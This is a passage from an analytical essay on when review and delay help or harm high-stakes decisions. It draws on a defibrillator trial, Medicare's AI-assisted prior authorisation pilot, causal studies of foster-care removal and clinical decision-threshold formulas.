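| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Both new settings greatly reduced errors of acting, which here were shocks or bursts of pacing that patients didn't need. Patients in the high-rate group received a first inappropriate treatment at 0.21 times the rate of the conventional group, and those in the delayed group at 0.24 times.

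Fewer patients died, too. The death rate in the high-rate group was 0.45 times that of the conventional group. In the delayed group it was 0.56 times, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a deliberate wait prevents mistakes than that it saves lives. Doctors had feared that the longer wait would kill more people than it saved, and the trial makes that very unlikely.

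The reason deaths fell is uncertain, but shocks can weaken the heart muscle, provoke new abnormal rhythms and cause blood clots. In an earlier trial, patients who had received inappropriate shocks were twice as likely to die, but a failing heart might cause both the shocks and the death. MADIT-RIT avoids that problem because it assigned patients at random, but few of them died, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

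Other research also supports waiting. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in the PREPARE study, 9 percent of patients whose defibrillators had less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17 percent of other patients. The patients with less aggressive settings didn't faint more often from abnormal rhythms. Another trial, ADVANCE III, compared devices that acted when 18 of 24 heartbeats were fast with devices that required 30 of 40. The devices that waited longer gave fewer inappropriate shocks, also without more fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices ignored any heart rate below 220 beats per minute. Doctors attributed no deaths in the registry to that setting.

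Waiting helps here because the device keeps measuring the heart, and if the rhythm returns to normal within the minute, no shock is needed. This wait therefore has option value, unlike the time a request spends waiting for someone to review it.

The delayed setting also waited longer at heart rates where mistakes were more common and the danger was lower. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* notes that the conventional devices in MADIT-RIT gave a great deal of inappropriate pacing at 170 to 200 beats a minute. The delayed devices waited a minute at those rates, but only 2.5 seconds at 250 or more, where the patient could soon collapse.

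The trial doesn't show that human approval would help, because no person reviewed anything. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests asking patients to confirm through a phone app to prevent unneeded treatment. But the patients who most need a shock are unconscious or about to be, so the device would have to deliver it if nobody answered. Patients could then veto a shock, but the device wouldn't need their approval first.

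### Medicare's experiment with prior authorisation

When an insurer requires prior authorisation, the approval process delays treatment. Private insurers in the United States use prior authorisation widely, but traditional Medicare, which mostly covers people aged 65 and over, long required it for only a few services. That changed on January 1, 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), pays technology companies to review requests with the help of AI.

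The pilot began with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot excludes emergency care and services for which delay would pose a substantial risk. The companies normally have three days to decide, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.

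Software can help approve a request, but a human clinician at the company must review every refusal. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as they like, or treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare. If the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims refuses to pay, the doctor and the patient can appeal. Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, in which case the review happens after treatment but before payment. So WISeR doesn't forbid treatment without approval, but a doctor who goes ahead risks not being paid, and the patient may have to pay instead.

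CMS argues that the pilot protects patients as well as public money. Traditional Medicare pays for each service separately. Yaver (2026), a critic of WISeR, acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that this can encourage doctors to order care that patients don't need. Unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. CMS says it chose services that had a history of fraud or overuse and existing Medicare rules about who qualifies. It hopes that software will approve most good requests almost immediately. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules, which would give reviewers more time for the others.

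The companies often missed their deadlines during the first months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, which reviews requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, it wrote to Zyter, the Arizona company, after learning that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February.

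The *Snapshot Report* from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell covers an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. Procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks, so the pilot appears to have added two to six weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals said that answers took 15 to 20 days on average for both urgent and routine requests. Urgency therefore did not shorten the average wait there, unlike in MADIT-RIT, where the defibrillators waited less when the danger was greater.

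Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so neither is a neutral source. But CMS's own letters confirm serious delays. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, acknowledged procedural problems. Most of these figures come from the first four months, so they may reflect a badly managed launch more than how the pilot will work in later years.

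Ohio may have had delays without any real review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. In March, one provider in Ohio said that some cases had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. If Innovaccer was still approving everything then, its catch rate was zero and the delays had no benefit.

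### How many of the refusals were wrong?

Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These numbers don't show how many refusals were mistaken. CMS chose these services because it believed patients were getting too many of them, so a successful pilot would also produce refusals.

The evidence is better for the private plans that cover many Medicare patients. In 2022, government inspectors found that 13 percent of the requests these plans refused had met Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. That figure is a share of refused requests, whereas the wrongful block rate is a share of warranted requests. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests and refuses 100, 13 of them wrongly. If the 900 it approves are all warranted, the wrongful block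 rate is 13 out of 913, or 1.4 percent. A low rate means that most patients with a good case get approval, though it can still affect many people when a plan handles millions of requests.

Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of the private plans' refusals in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't assume that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong. But some of those who didn't appeal may also have had a good case, and their refusals stood.

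WISeR's payment scheme makes this problem more serious. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, so a company that approved everything would earn nothing. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS says it will audit their decisions and penalise inaccurate ones. But EFF found that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals could still be profitable.

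### What patients lose while they wait

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington State, had such severe back pain that he couldn't drive or leave the house. His doctor recommended a steroid injection, which Medicare had previously covered with little delay. According to Cantwell's office, the reviewers refused the request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the doctor first applied. Edgerly had already cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He could walk again after the injection.

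The delay didn't permanently disable Edgerly, but he can't get those weeks back, and no payment could make up for the pain. His case shows what a delay can do, but not how often this happens. Doctors in Ohio also described patients crying in pain while they waited. But as Hanson points out, CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care or show what happened to individual patients.

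The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* quotes a criticism that prior authorisation in general causes "real and often irreversible harm". Published evidence on the WISeR pilot shows long delays and a good deal of pain, but does not yet show lasting damage to many patients' health. Researchers would need to compare similar patients in states with and without the pilot to measure lasting damage.

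The case for requiring approval also differs between services, though WISeR gives requests for neck fusion and steroid injections the same three-day target. Neck fusion permanently joins bones in the spine, so an unnecessary operation can't simply be undone. A patient whose condition is stable can usually have the operation a few weeks later, so a second opinion could be well worth the wait. A steroid injection wears off, and a patient in severe pain suffers every day without it, so there is much less reason to delay it.

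In June, a House committee approved a bill that would have cut off funding for the WISeR pilot, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. CMS may instead expand the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services it could add. The pilot now mostly covers conditions for which waiting means pain, but the same delays could cause cancer patients lasting harm.

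## Is a child at risk harmed more by being left at home or by being removed?

Wrongly leaving a child at home and wrongly removing one can both do permanent harm, whereas when an insurer wrongly approves a treatment, the main loss is often money. If social workers leave a child at home, the parents may injure or kill the child. A child who is removed loses daily life with parents, siblings and friends, and may end up with a neglectful foster family or in an institution where other children are violent.

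Human investigators, committees and judges made all the decisions described here.

### Deaths in families the authorities already knew

In many cases where a child dies from abuse, the authorities already knew the family. Texas counted 124 deaths from abuse or neglect in fiscal 2025, and in half of them the child or the perpetrator had a history with child protective services, according to Texas DFPS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Child Maltreatment Fatalities and Near Fatalities Annual Report* (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026), citing the latest federal report, reports 1,480 deaths in 48 states, including 659 babies under one.

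When a child dies in a family known to a child protection agency, removal would not necessarily have prevented the death. New York City investigated 95 child deaths in 2024, and 47 of the children came from families known to its Administration for Children's Services. The agency's *Systemic Child Fatality Review* counts a family as known if any adult in the household was the subject of an allegation in the previous ten years. The allegation may have concerned a different child, or been made before the child who died was born. Investigators concluded that maltreatment played a part in 15 of the 47 deaths, and seven of the 47 were homicides. Twenty involved possible sleep injuries or unsafe sleeping conditions, and providing a safe cot may be a better remedy for those risks than foster care.

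To prevent even the seven homicides, someone would have had to identify the right families in advance. The agency responded to more than 51,000 reports that year, and most of those families will never kill a child. The count of deaths also leaves out the agency's successes, the children who would have died at home but are alive in foster care.

Comparing totals before and after a policy change doesn't tell us much either. Texas had 38 percent fewer children in care in August 2025 than four years earlier, but its death counts are a poor measure of the effect because the state also narrowed its legal definition of neglect in fiscal 2022, which lowered the number of deaths it counts. The national figures are disputed for a similar reason. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026), from a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, notes that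 known deaths fell by 12 percent between 2022 and 2024, while entries into foster care fell by about 6 percent. Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) replies that the latest fall in deaths reflects changes in how states count them. Even if the fall is real, it could have happened for reasons unrelated to foster care.

Reports of harm in care are hard to interpret too. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2024) reports that Swedish inspectors who examined 368 group homes found violence between children in 11 percent, violence by staff in 7 percent and sexual violence in 3 percent. Baron and Gross (2022) note in *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?* that close to a fifth of prisoners in the United States were once foster children. But most of these prisoners had troubled lives before they entered care, and might have gone to prison anyway.

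Doyle (2007), who studied foster care in Illinois, explains that simply comparing removed children with others can mislead in either direction. Abuse at home may have caused problems that people blame on foster care. But investigators tend to remove the children who stand to gain the most, so the average result may overstate the benefit of removal for a child whose case is less clear.

### Learning from strict and lenient officials

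Researchers can't ethically choose at random which children to remove from their homes. But chance often decides which official handles a case, and some officials are stricter than others. In Michigan, for example, a local office gives most new reports to the next investigator on a list. Of two children in similar danger, one may therefore be removed and the other left at home only because the first got a stricter investigator. Economists used the same approach to study slow and fast examiners of disability claims.

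The effect of removal is then:

(difference in outcomes) / (difference in removal rates)

Suppose strict investigators handle the cases of 10,000 children and remove 500 of them, while lenient investigators handle 10,000 similar cases and remove 300 children. Later, 2,000 children in the first group and 2,026 in the second are the subject of a new abuse allegation. The strict investigators removed 200 more children, and 26 fewer children in their group were the subject of a new allegation. Removal therefore lowered the chance of a new allegation by 26/200, or 13 percentage points, for the children whose removal depended on which investigator they were assigned.

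Those 200 children are the marginal cases, so the calculation doesn't apply to children in such obvious danger that every investigator would remove them, or to children no investigator would remove.

The method depends on three assumptions. Chance must decide which official handles each case, so the Michigan researchers left out allegations of sexual abuse, which tend to go to experienced investigators. Strict officials must also remove nearly every child whom lenient ones would remove. Finally, officials must affect children's later lives only through the decision whether to remove them. If strict investigators also arranged better drug treatment for parents, the estimated effect of removal would include the benefits of that treatment.

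### Michigan: children did better after they went home

*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) applied this method to 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. Only about 2 percent of these led to foster care. For marginal cases, removal cut the chance of a later allegation of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5 percent among comparable children who stayed at home. Confirmed maltreatment fell by 5.3 points, or more than half.

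The children also did better at school. They attended about ten more days a year, and their mathematics scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly from the 33rd percentile in the state to the 46th. The mathematics result is less certain than the safety result because it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Fewer allegations might just mean that teachers and neighbours stopped reporting. In that case, people would probably still report the worst abuse, so the remaining reports would be more serious and investigators would confirm a larger share of them. Gross and Baron found no clear sign of such an increase.

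Surprisingly, the gains emerged about three to five years after removal, when most of the children were living with their parents again. Children spent an average of 19 months in care, and in the first year the researchers detected no difference between them and the children who stayed at home. About 85 percent of the marginal children returned to their parents on leaving care.

Gross and Baron think the parents had changed. While the children were away, parents could get free addiction treatment, counselling and parenting classes, and a court had to agree that the home was safe before a child could return. Adults who had maltreated a child were also less likely to maltreat any child in later years if the first victim had gone into care. Services alone don't seem to have been enough, because families who got similar services without losing their children showed little improvement. This also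 makes it less likely that strict investigators helped children mainly by arranging more services.

In a later paper, Baron and Gross followed children from nearly 120,000 investigations into adulthood. In marginal cases, removal reduced the chance of an arrest by age 19 from 37 percent to 12 percent, and the chance of a conviction by 28 percentage points. The benefit was largest for children who had probably suffered the worst maltreatment, and small and uncertain for those whose cases were probably milder.

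In Michigan, leaving children at home when removal was a close call did lasting damage. But neither paper measured deaths, so the Michigan results don't show whether removal saved lives.

### Sweden: more deaths, mainly from suicide

In Sweden, removal appears to have caused the deaths of some of the children it was meant to protect. A local committee that wants to remove a child without the family's consent must ask a court, and the courts assign cases to judges in rotation. The hearing usually takes about an hour, and the judge and three lay jurors then normally deliberate for less than 15 minutes. They decide only whether the child goes into care, so a strict judge is unlikely to affect the child in some other way.

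Helénsdotter collected the judgments from 2001 to 2019 and linked them to national records of deaths, crimes and hospital visits, which gave 26,579 observations. In marginal cases, removal added 6.8 percentage points to the risk that a child would die by the year they turned 19. The risk was 1.8 percent among comparable children who were not removed. Suicide accounted for most of the increase, and most of the suicides happened while the child was still in care.

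A simple comparison of removed and unremoved children misses this, because it shows no significant difference in mortality. One likely reason is that Swedish law doesn't allow courts to remove a child for mental illness alone. Judges therefore leave some suicidal children at home, which raises the death rate among the children who stay.

Helénsdotter also asked local authorities about the removed children who had died of unnatural causes, and obtained information on 56 deaths. Poor care contributed to more than half of them. The most common failing was inadequate psychiatric treatment, in 25 cases. A child who moves to another area has to join a new clinic's queue, and many children wait more than two months for treatment to start. Among children aged ten and over, removal reduced planned psychiatric visits but increased hospital admissions for mental illness, which suggests that the children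 were losing treatment rather than getting better. Violence or bad influence from other children in the same home contributed to at least a fifth of the deaths.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The mortality estimate uses 11,061 observations, of which 80 ended in a death. These 80 involved 70 children, because some had more than one court case. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Helénsdotter calculates that the study had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. When the chance of detection is that low, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high.

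The headline figure of 6.8 is also an extrapolation. Moving from the most lenient judge to the strictest raised a child's chance of removal only from 78 to 93 percent, with an increase in mortality of one percentage point. The 6.8 comes from scaling that result up to the full step from no removal to certain removal. Helénsdotter estimates that removing marginal children caused about 22 extra deaths in the sample, or about five at the low end of the confidence interval. Even five would be serious, since removal is meant to keep children safe.

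### Older results from Illinois and new ones from Denmark

Doyle's study of Illinois, the first to use this method, also found harm. School-age children who went into care in marginal cases had higher rates of delinquency and teenage births, and earned less as adults, by about $1,300 every three months according to Gross and Baron. Baron and Gross report that a second paper by Doyle found that removal tripled the rates of arrest, conviction and imprisonment in adulthood. These effects, like the Swedish mortality estimate, are very large, and Doyle advises caution in interpreting his results for that reason.

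The newest study, *Before and after out-of-home placement* (Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz, 2026), is more encouraging but addresses a different question. It followed about 20,000 Danish children who first entered care between 2013 and 2016 and compared them with others who entered care three years later. Among children enrolled in school, absence fell by 5 percentage points in the first year after placement and by 8 in the second. The share of children aged 15 and over who faced a criminal charge in a given month fell by about 3 percentage points in the second year.

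However, school enrolment fell after placement, so the improvement in attendance leaves out children who had dropped out of school altogether. Attendance and hospital visits were already changing differently in the two groups before anyone entered care, so Cavalca and colleagues are wary of saying that placement caused the later changes in either. The study also describes the average child in care, not the marginal one, and only 11 percent of the placements went ahead without consent. The Danish and Swedish findings may therefore be compatible, since placement in the same country could help children who clearly need care and harm those about whom judges disagree.

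### Why do the results conflict?

The three studies of marginal cases differ in several ways at once:

| | Illinois | Michigan | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2003 | 2008–2016 | 2001–2019 |
| Officials whose strictness varied | Investigators | Investigators | Judges |
| Children | School age | School age; most marginal cases aged 10 or under | Average age 14 in the study of deaths by 19 |
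| Time in care | Median over two years longer than in Michigan | 19 months on average | 25 months on average |
| Effect of removal | More delinquency and teenage births, lower earnings | Less reported maltreatment, better attendance, fewer arrests | More deaths and more crime |

The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different outcomes. Removal could protect children from their parents, as in Michigan, and also make some of them suicidal, as in Sweden. But the results for crime do conflict. In Sweden, removal sharply increased offending within a year, mostly while the children were in care, whereas in Michigan it reduced both juvenile detention and adult convictions.

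The length of stay could explain why Illinois did worse than Michigan. Foster children in Illinois stayed longer than in any other state at the time, and 45 percent of them lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 percent in Michigan. Gross and Baron consider this one of the most likely reasons for the difference, along with national reforms that improved foster care in the meantime. But length of stay doesn't explain the Swedish deaths, because Swedish stays were on average only about six months longer than Michigan's, and the rise in suicides was already clear nine months after the judgment.

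Age may matter more in Sweden. The Michigan gains were large for children aged ten and under, but small and statistically insignificant for older ones. The Swedish children in the study of deaths by 19 were mostly teenagers, and almost half had come to court because of their own behaviour, such as crime or drug use, a reason that is rare in the United States. In an earlier Swedish study, Lindquist and Santavirta found that people who first entered residential care as teenagers committed more crime as adults than people who never entered care, but found no such difference for those placed before age 13.

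Evidence on the youngest children is mixed. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2019) found that among American children investigated before the age of six, removal improved girls' test scores but had no detectable effect on boys. Gross and Baron argue that this study may understate the benefits, because it covers only cases in which the investigator found enough evidence of maltreatment, and strict and lenient investigators may also differ in how often they find it. Age is a poor explanation for the gap between the Michigan and Illinois results, since both of those studies looked at schoolchildren.

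Differences in the severity of the cases can't easily explain why the Michigan and Swedish results conflict. Michigan investigators chose among all reported families, while Swedish judges saw only children whom a caseworker, a supervisor and a committee already wanted to remove, and approved removal in 89 percent of cases. You might therefore expect the children the Swedish judges disagreed about to have been in greater danger at home than those the Michigan investigators disagreed about, and to have gained more from removal, but the Michigan children gained more.

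But the Swedish judges may have disagreed about something other than severity. The law on mental illness is unclear, so cases that depended largely on the child's mental health were more than twice as common among the marginal cases as in the whole group. If these children were the most likely to be harmed when psychiatric treatment was interrupted, then the choice of judge had the most influence on whether children went into care in the cases where care was most dangerous.

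The quality of care is probably the best explanation for the Swedish deaths. Helénsdotter scored local authorities on their practices, such as whether they had an agreement to work with child psychiatrists. Removal had almost no effect on deaths from suicide and overdose in the top quarter of authorities, but the effect was 7.8 percentage points higher in the rest. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and well-run authorities may have other advantages, such as better hospitals. However, the difference fits what the authorities' own files show about the deaths.

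The effect of removal also depends on what life is like for children who stay at home. Swedish families can get free health care for their children and a good deal of practical help while keeping them at home. In the United States, entering foster care makes a child eligible for services that poor families may otherwise struggle to get. Removal may therefore look better in Michigan partly because staying at home was worse there than in Sweden.

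No single difference explains all the results, and researchers can't reliably separate the explanations with only three places to compare. But the studies undermine any general claim that one error is safer than the other. An extra reviewer who blocked marginal removals would probably have helped children in Illinois in the 1990s and harmed children in Michigan twenty years later.

### What would a delay of hours or days do?

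All the studies of marginal cases compare removal with no removal. They are therefore useful for judging the effects of a reviewer refusing to approve a removal, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of delaying approval by a day.

A short delay probably makes little difference to the long-term effects. In Michigan, the median time from the start of an investigation to placement was ten days, and the benefits appeared years later, apparently because parents had changed. A parent can go through addiction treatment just as well if it starts a day later. In Sweden, the harm seems to come from months of poor care, and most of the children were already in emergency care when the judge ruled.

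A short delay adds the risk that something terrible happens during it. Suppose a child at home faces a 20 percent chance of serious injury over a year, and the risk is constant. The hazard formula then gives a 0.06 percent chance of injury in one day, or six in 10,000. Over ten days, the chance is about six in 1,000. If foster care also carries some risk of injury, the delay adds less risk than these figures.

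But the risk is unlikely to be constant. In Denmark, hospital visits rose sharply around the month in which children entered care, and Cavalca and colleagues infer that a crisis sometimes triggers the decision to remove a child. The hours after a crisis may be far more dangerous than an average day, especially if a violent parent knows that somebody has made a report, or they may be safer because the parent knows that officials are watching. We can't determine which from yearly figures.

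The Danish study comes closest to measuring the effect of a delay, since it compares children who entered care with others who entered it later. But the gap is three years, and the second group wasn't waiting for anyone's approval. Many of those children may not have needed care at the earlier date. In Sweden, about a fifth of the children whose first petition failed in court went into care after a second one, on average two and a half years later. These children had fresh grounds for removal, so their cases don't show how waiting affects a child whose situation stays the same.

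To study short delays, researchers would need better records. For each child, agencies would have to log when a worker decided that removal was necessary, when the worker asked for approval, when the reviewer answered and when the child left home. Researchers could then use hospital and police records to find out which children were hurt between the decision and the removal. Agencies would also have to follow the children whose removal the reviewer refused, because some will have been spared a needless separation and others will have suffered more abuse.

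The next step would be to find delays that have nothing to do with the child, such as those caused by a supervisor who is slow to answer the phone. As in the study of disability claims, researchers would need to separate slow supervisors from strict ones. Comparing weekends with weekdays would be less reliable, because weekend emergencies may differ from weekday ones.

Such a study would have to be very large if it looked only at the worst outcomes. Suppose a longer wait raises the chance of a serious injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers would need about 78,000 children in each group. New York City's agency received reports about 64,305 children in all of 2024, and it removes only some of the children it investigates. Researchers would therefore have to pool data from many places or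 look at more common events, such as emergency department visits.

A randomised trial may also be possible. *Better Together?* (2025) reports one inside a child protection agency, where social workers saw an algorithm's risk scores for randomly chosen households while discussing whether to investigate. The workers still made every decision. A trial of approval times could randomly give half of all households a faster route, such as a senior supervisor who is always free to take the call, and leave the rest with the usual procedure, so that no child would wait longer than they do now.

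## How can the two errors be compared when neither can be compensated?

Officials who decide whether to remove a child from home cannot compensate for either mistake, but they still have to choose. They can compare the two errors without putting a price on a childhood or a life if they can judge how likely the action is to be warranted and how many times worse one error is than the other. Doctors reason this way when they have to decide on a treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis.

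### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an action is warranted. Let A be the harm of taking it when it is unwarranted, and W the harm of not taking it when it is warranted. The expected harm of a choice is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. For acting, this is (1 − p)A, because acting counts as an error only if the action was unwarranted. For doing nothing, it is pW. Acting is better when pW is larger than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to:

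p > A / (A + W)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and people should act whenever the action is more likely warranted than not. If wrongly doing nothing is four times as bad (W = 4A), the threshold falls to 1/5. A doctor who treats patients who each have a 20 percent chance of having a disease will treat, on average, four people who don't have it for every one who does. That is acceptable if one missed case is as bad as four needless treatments.

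The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the simple choice between treating and not treating to their work of 1975, though many people credit the rule to their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B is the same as W and H the same as A, so the two formulas are equivalent. Some American judges use a formula of the same form for injunctions.

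Doctors often follow such thresholds without calculating them. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when the patient probably has something else. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to A, so nobody has to say what a life is worth in money. But someone who regards both losses as infinitely bad can't use the rule, because two infinite harms have no meaningful ratio.

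### What counts as harm

The harm of wrongly acting (A) and the harm of wrongly waiting (W) are both measured against what would have happened if the decision had been right. A child whose removal is warranted still suffers from losing daily life with the family, so removal spares the child less harm than it first appears, and W is smaller. Better foster care reduces that suffering, which raises W, and it also lowers A. Both changes lower the threshold for removing a child.

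An official can also easily count the same risk twice or leave it out. Suppose one in ten children living in dangerous homes suffers a serious injury, and an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular home is dangerous. The chance of injury is then 5 percent. If the official sets p at 50 percent and W at the full harm of an injury, the calculation overstates the danger tenfold. If p is 5 percent and W is the average harm of living in a dangerous home, the calculation understates it tenfold, because both numbers already account for the children who escape injury.

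Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. Doctors may give blood thinners to a patient who has had a blood clot in order to prevent another one. If the "disease" means a second clot, its probability already includes the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. They suggest taking the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and asking how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. The answer is:

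(risk of harm from treatment) / (share of clots that treatment prevents)

Suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots. For a patient who considers a serious bleed as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile if the risk of another clot is above 2.5 percent. For a patient who considers the bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. Two patients with the same medical facts can therefore reasonably choose differently.

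### When is review worth the wait?

Prior approval adds a third choice, asking a reviewer first. Let c be the catch rate, b the wrongful block rate, and d the probability that the harm occurs during the approval window, counting only harm that prompt action would have prevented.

Review stops a share c of the unwarranted actions, so compared with acting at once it prevents an expected harm of (1 − p)cA. A warranted action can fail in two ways. With probability d, approval comes too late. If it doesn't, the reviewer may still refuse by mistake, which adds (1 − d)b. Review therefore beats acting at once when:

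(1 − p)cA > p[d + (1 − d)b]W

Suppose 90 percent of proposed actions are warranted and the two errors are equally bad (A = W = 1). The reviewer stops 60 percent of the unwarranted actions and 5 percent of the warranted ones. If d is 1 percent, review prevents 0.060 units of harm per case and causes 0.054, so it is worthwhile. If d is 2 percent, review causes 0.062 units and is not worthwhile. Review breaks even when d is about 1.75 percent, so if the harm strikes at a constant rate of 1 percent a day, the reviewer has about 42 hours to decide.

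With the same reviewer and equally bad errors, even an instant review does more harm than good whenever more than 92 percent of the proposed actions are warranted. There are then so few mistakes to catch that wrongful refusals outnumber the mistakes caught.

When most proposed actions are unwarranted, the alternative to review is to do nothing. Review beats doing nothing when:

p(1 − d)(1 − b)W > (1 − p)(1 − c)A

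The left side is the harm that warranted actions prevent when they get through in time, and the right side is the harm from unwarranted actions that the reviewer misses. Together, the two conditions give a range of probabilities in which review is the best choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* describes a similar range for medical tests. Below it, doctors should withhold treatment, and above it, they should treat without testing. For the reviewer in the example, the ranges are:

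| Ratio of harms | Chance that harm occurs during the window | Do nothing if p is below | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = A | 1% | 30% | 91% |
| W = A | 20% | 34% | 71% |
| W = 4A | 1% | 10% | 72% |
| W = 4A | 20% | 12% | 38% |

A longer wait narrows the range of p in which review is the best choice, mostly by lowering its upper end. For that range to exist at all, a warranted action must be more likely to get through in time than an unwarranted one is to get through. The reviewer in the example lets 40 percent of unwarranted actions through, so once fewer than 40 percent of warranted ones get through in time, review is never the best choice, whatever the value of p and however bad either error is.

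The formula also covers damage that accumulates, if d stands for the share of W that a person suffers during the window. But it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time and treats c and b as the same in every case. A reviewer with more time may catch more mistakes, which can justify a longer wait. If extra time raised the catch rate in the example from 60 to 80 percent, the break-even value of d would rise from 1.75 to about 4 percent. These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

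Sepsis alerts allow a rough comparison. Clinicians who used the TREWS software confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Suppose they were always right and took an hour to confirm each alert, a delay associated in the New York study with about seven more deaths per thousand sepsis patients. Out of 1,000 alerts, 380 patients would have sepsis, and the wait would lead to about 2.7 more deaths. It would also spare 620 people antibiotics they didn't need. The wait would therefore be worthwhile only if a needless dose of antibiotics were at least as bad as a 1 in 230 chance of death, which seems too high for most patients. For a five-minute check, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 2,800, which is easier to defend. Both figures assume that the delay itself causes the extra deaths, which the New York study could not prove.

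### Keeping options open

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but sometimes people can wait and decide later. Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of needing an operation that surgeons can't undo, and A and W are both 100. The expected harm is 40 if the surgeon operates now and 60 if the surgeon never operates, so under the threshold rule the surgeon should operate. But if the patient's condition is stable and a test result will settle the question tomorrow, waiting a day reduces the expected harm from 40 to zero, so keeping the option open is worth 40.

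*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) used this reasoning in its redwood example to argue for delaying irreversible development. Economists often call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. A review has the same kind of value because it provides the reviewer's judgement, but it also causes harm through delay and wrongful refusals.

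Suppose there is a chance d that the patient's condition becomes inoperable overnight. The expected harm of waiting is then 60d. Waiting is still better than operating immediately if d is below two thirds, because the test result is so informative. If d is 1, waiting is the same as never operating, and only the threshold rule applies. If the test result will never arrive, waiting a day before operating has no benefit and adds an expected harm of 20d.

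In the redwood example, d is zero, so irreversibility favours delay. With climate change, as with the patient, waiting can also close off a choice. Sunstein describes the judge Richard Posner's argument that modest early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are like buying an option, because they would make it cheaper to slow or stop global warming later.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* objects that critics of precaution talk as though every choice carried equal risks on both sides. A country that decides against offshore oil wells might turn to nuclear power, which has its own dangers, but it could instead save energy, which has no comparable risk. The same objection applies to approval rules. If somebody can protect the patient or child in another way during the approval window, d may be close to zero, and the case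 for waiting is strong again.

The redwood example also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that officials learn about the consequences of development over time whether or not they allow it. A biopsy result arrives in the same way. But sometimes people learn only by acting, as when a doctor finds out whether a drug suits a patient by prescribing it. Delay then postpones the information too, and starting with a small dose may be better than waiting.

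### Drug approval

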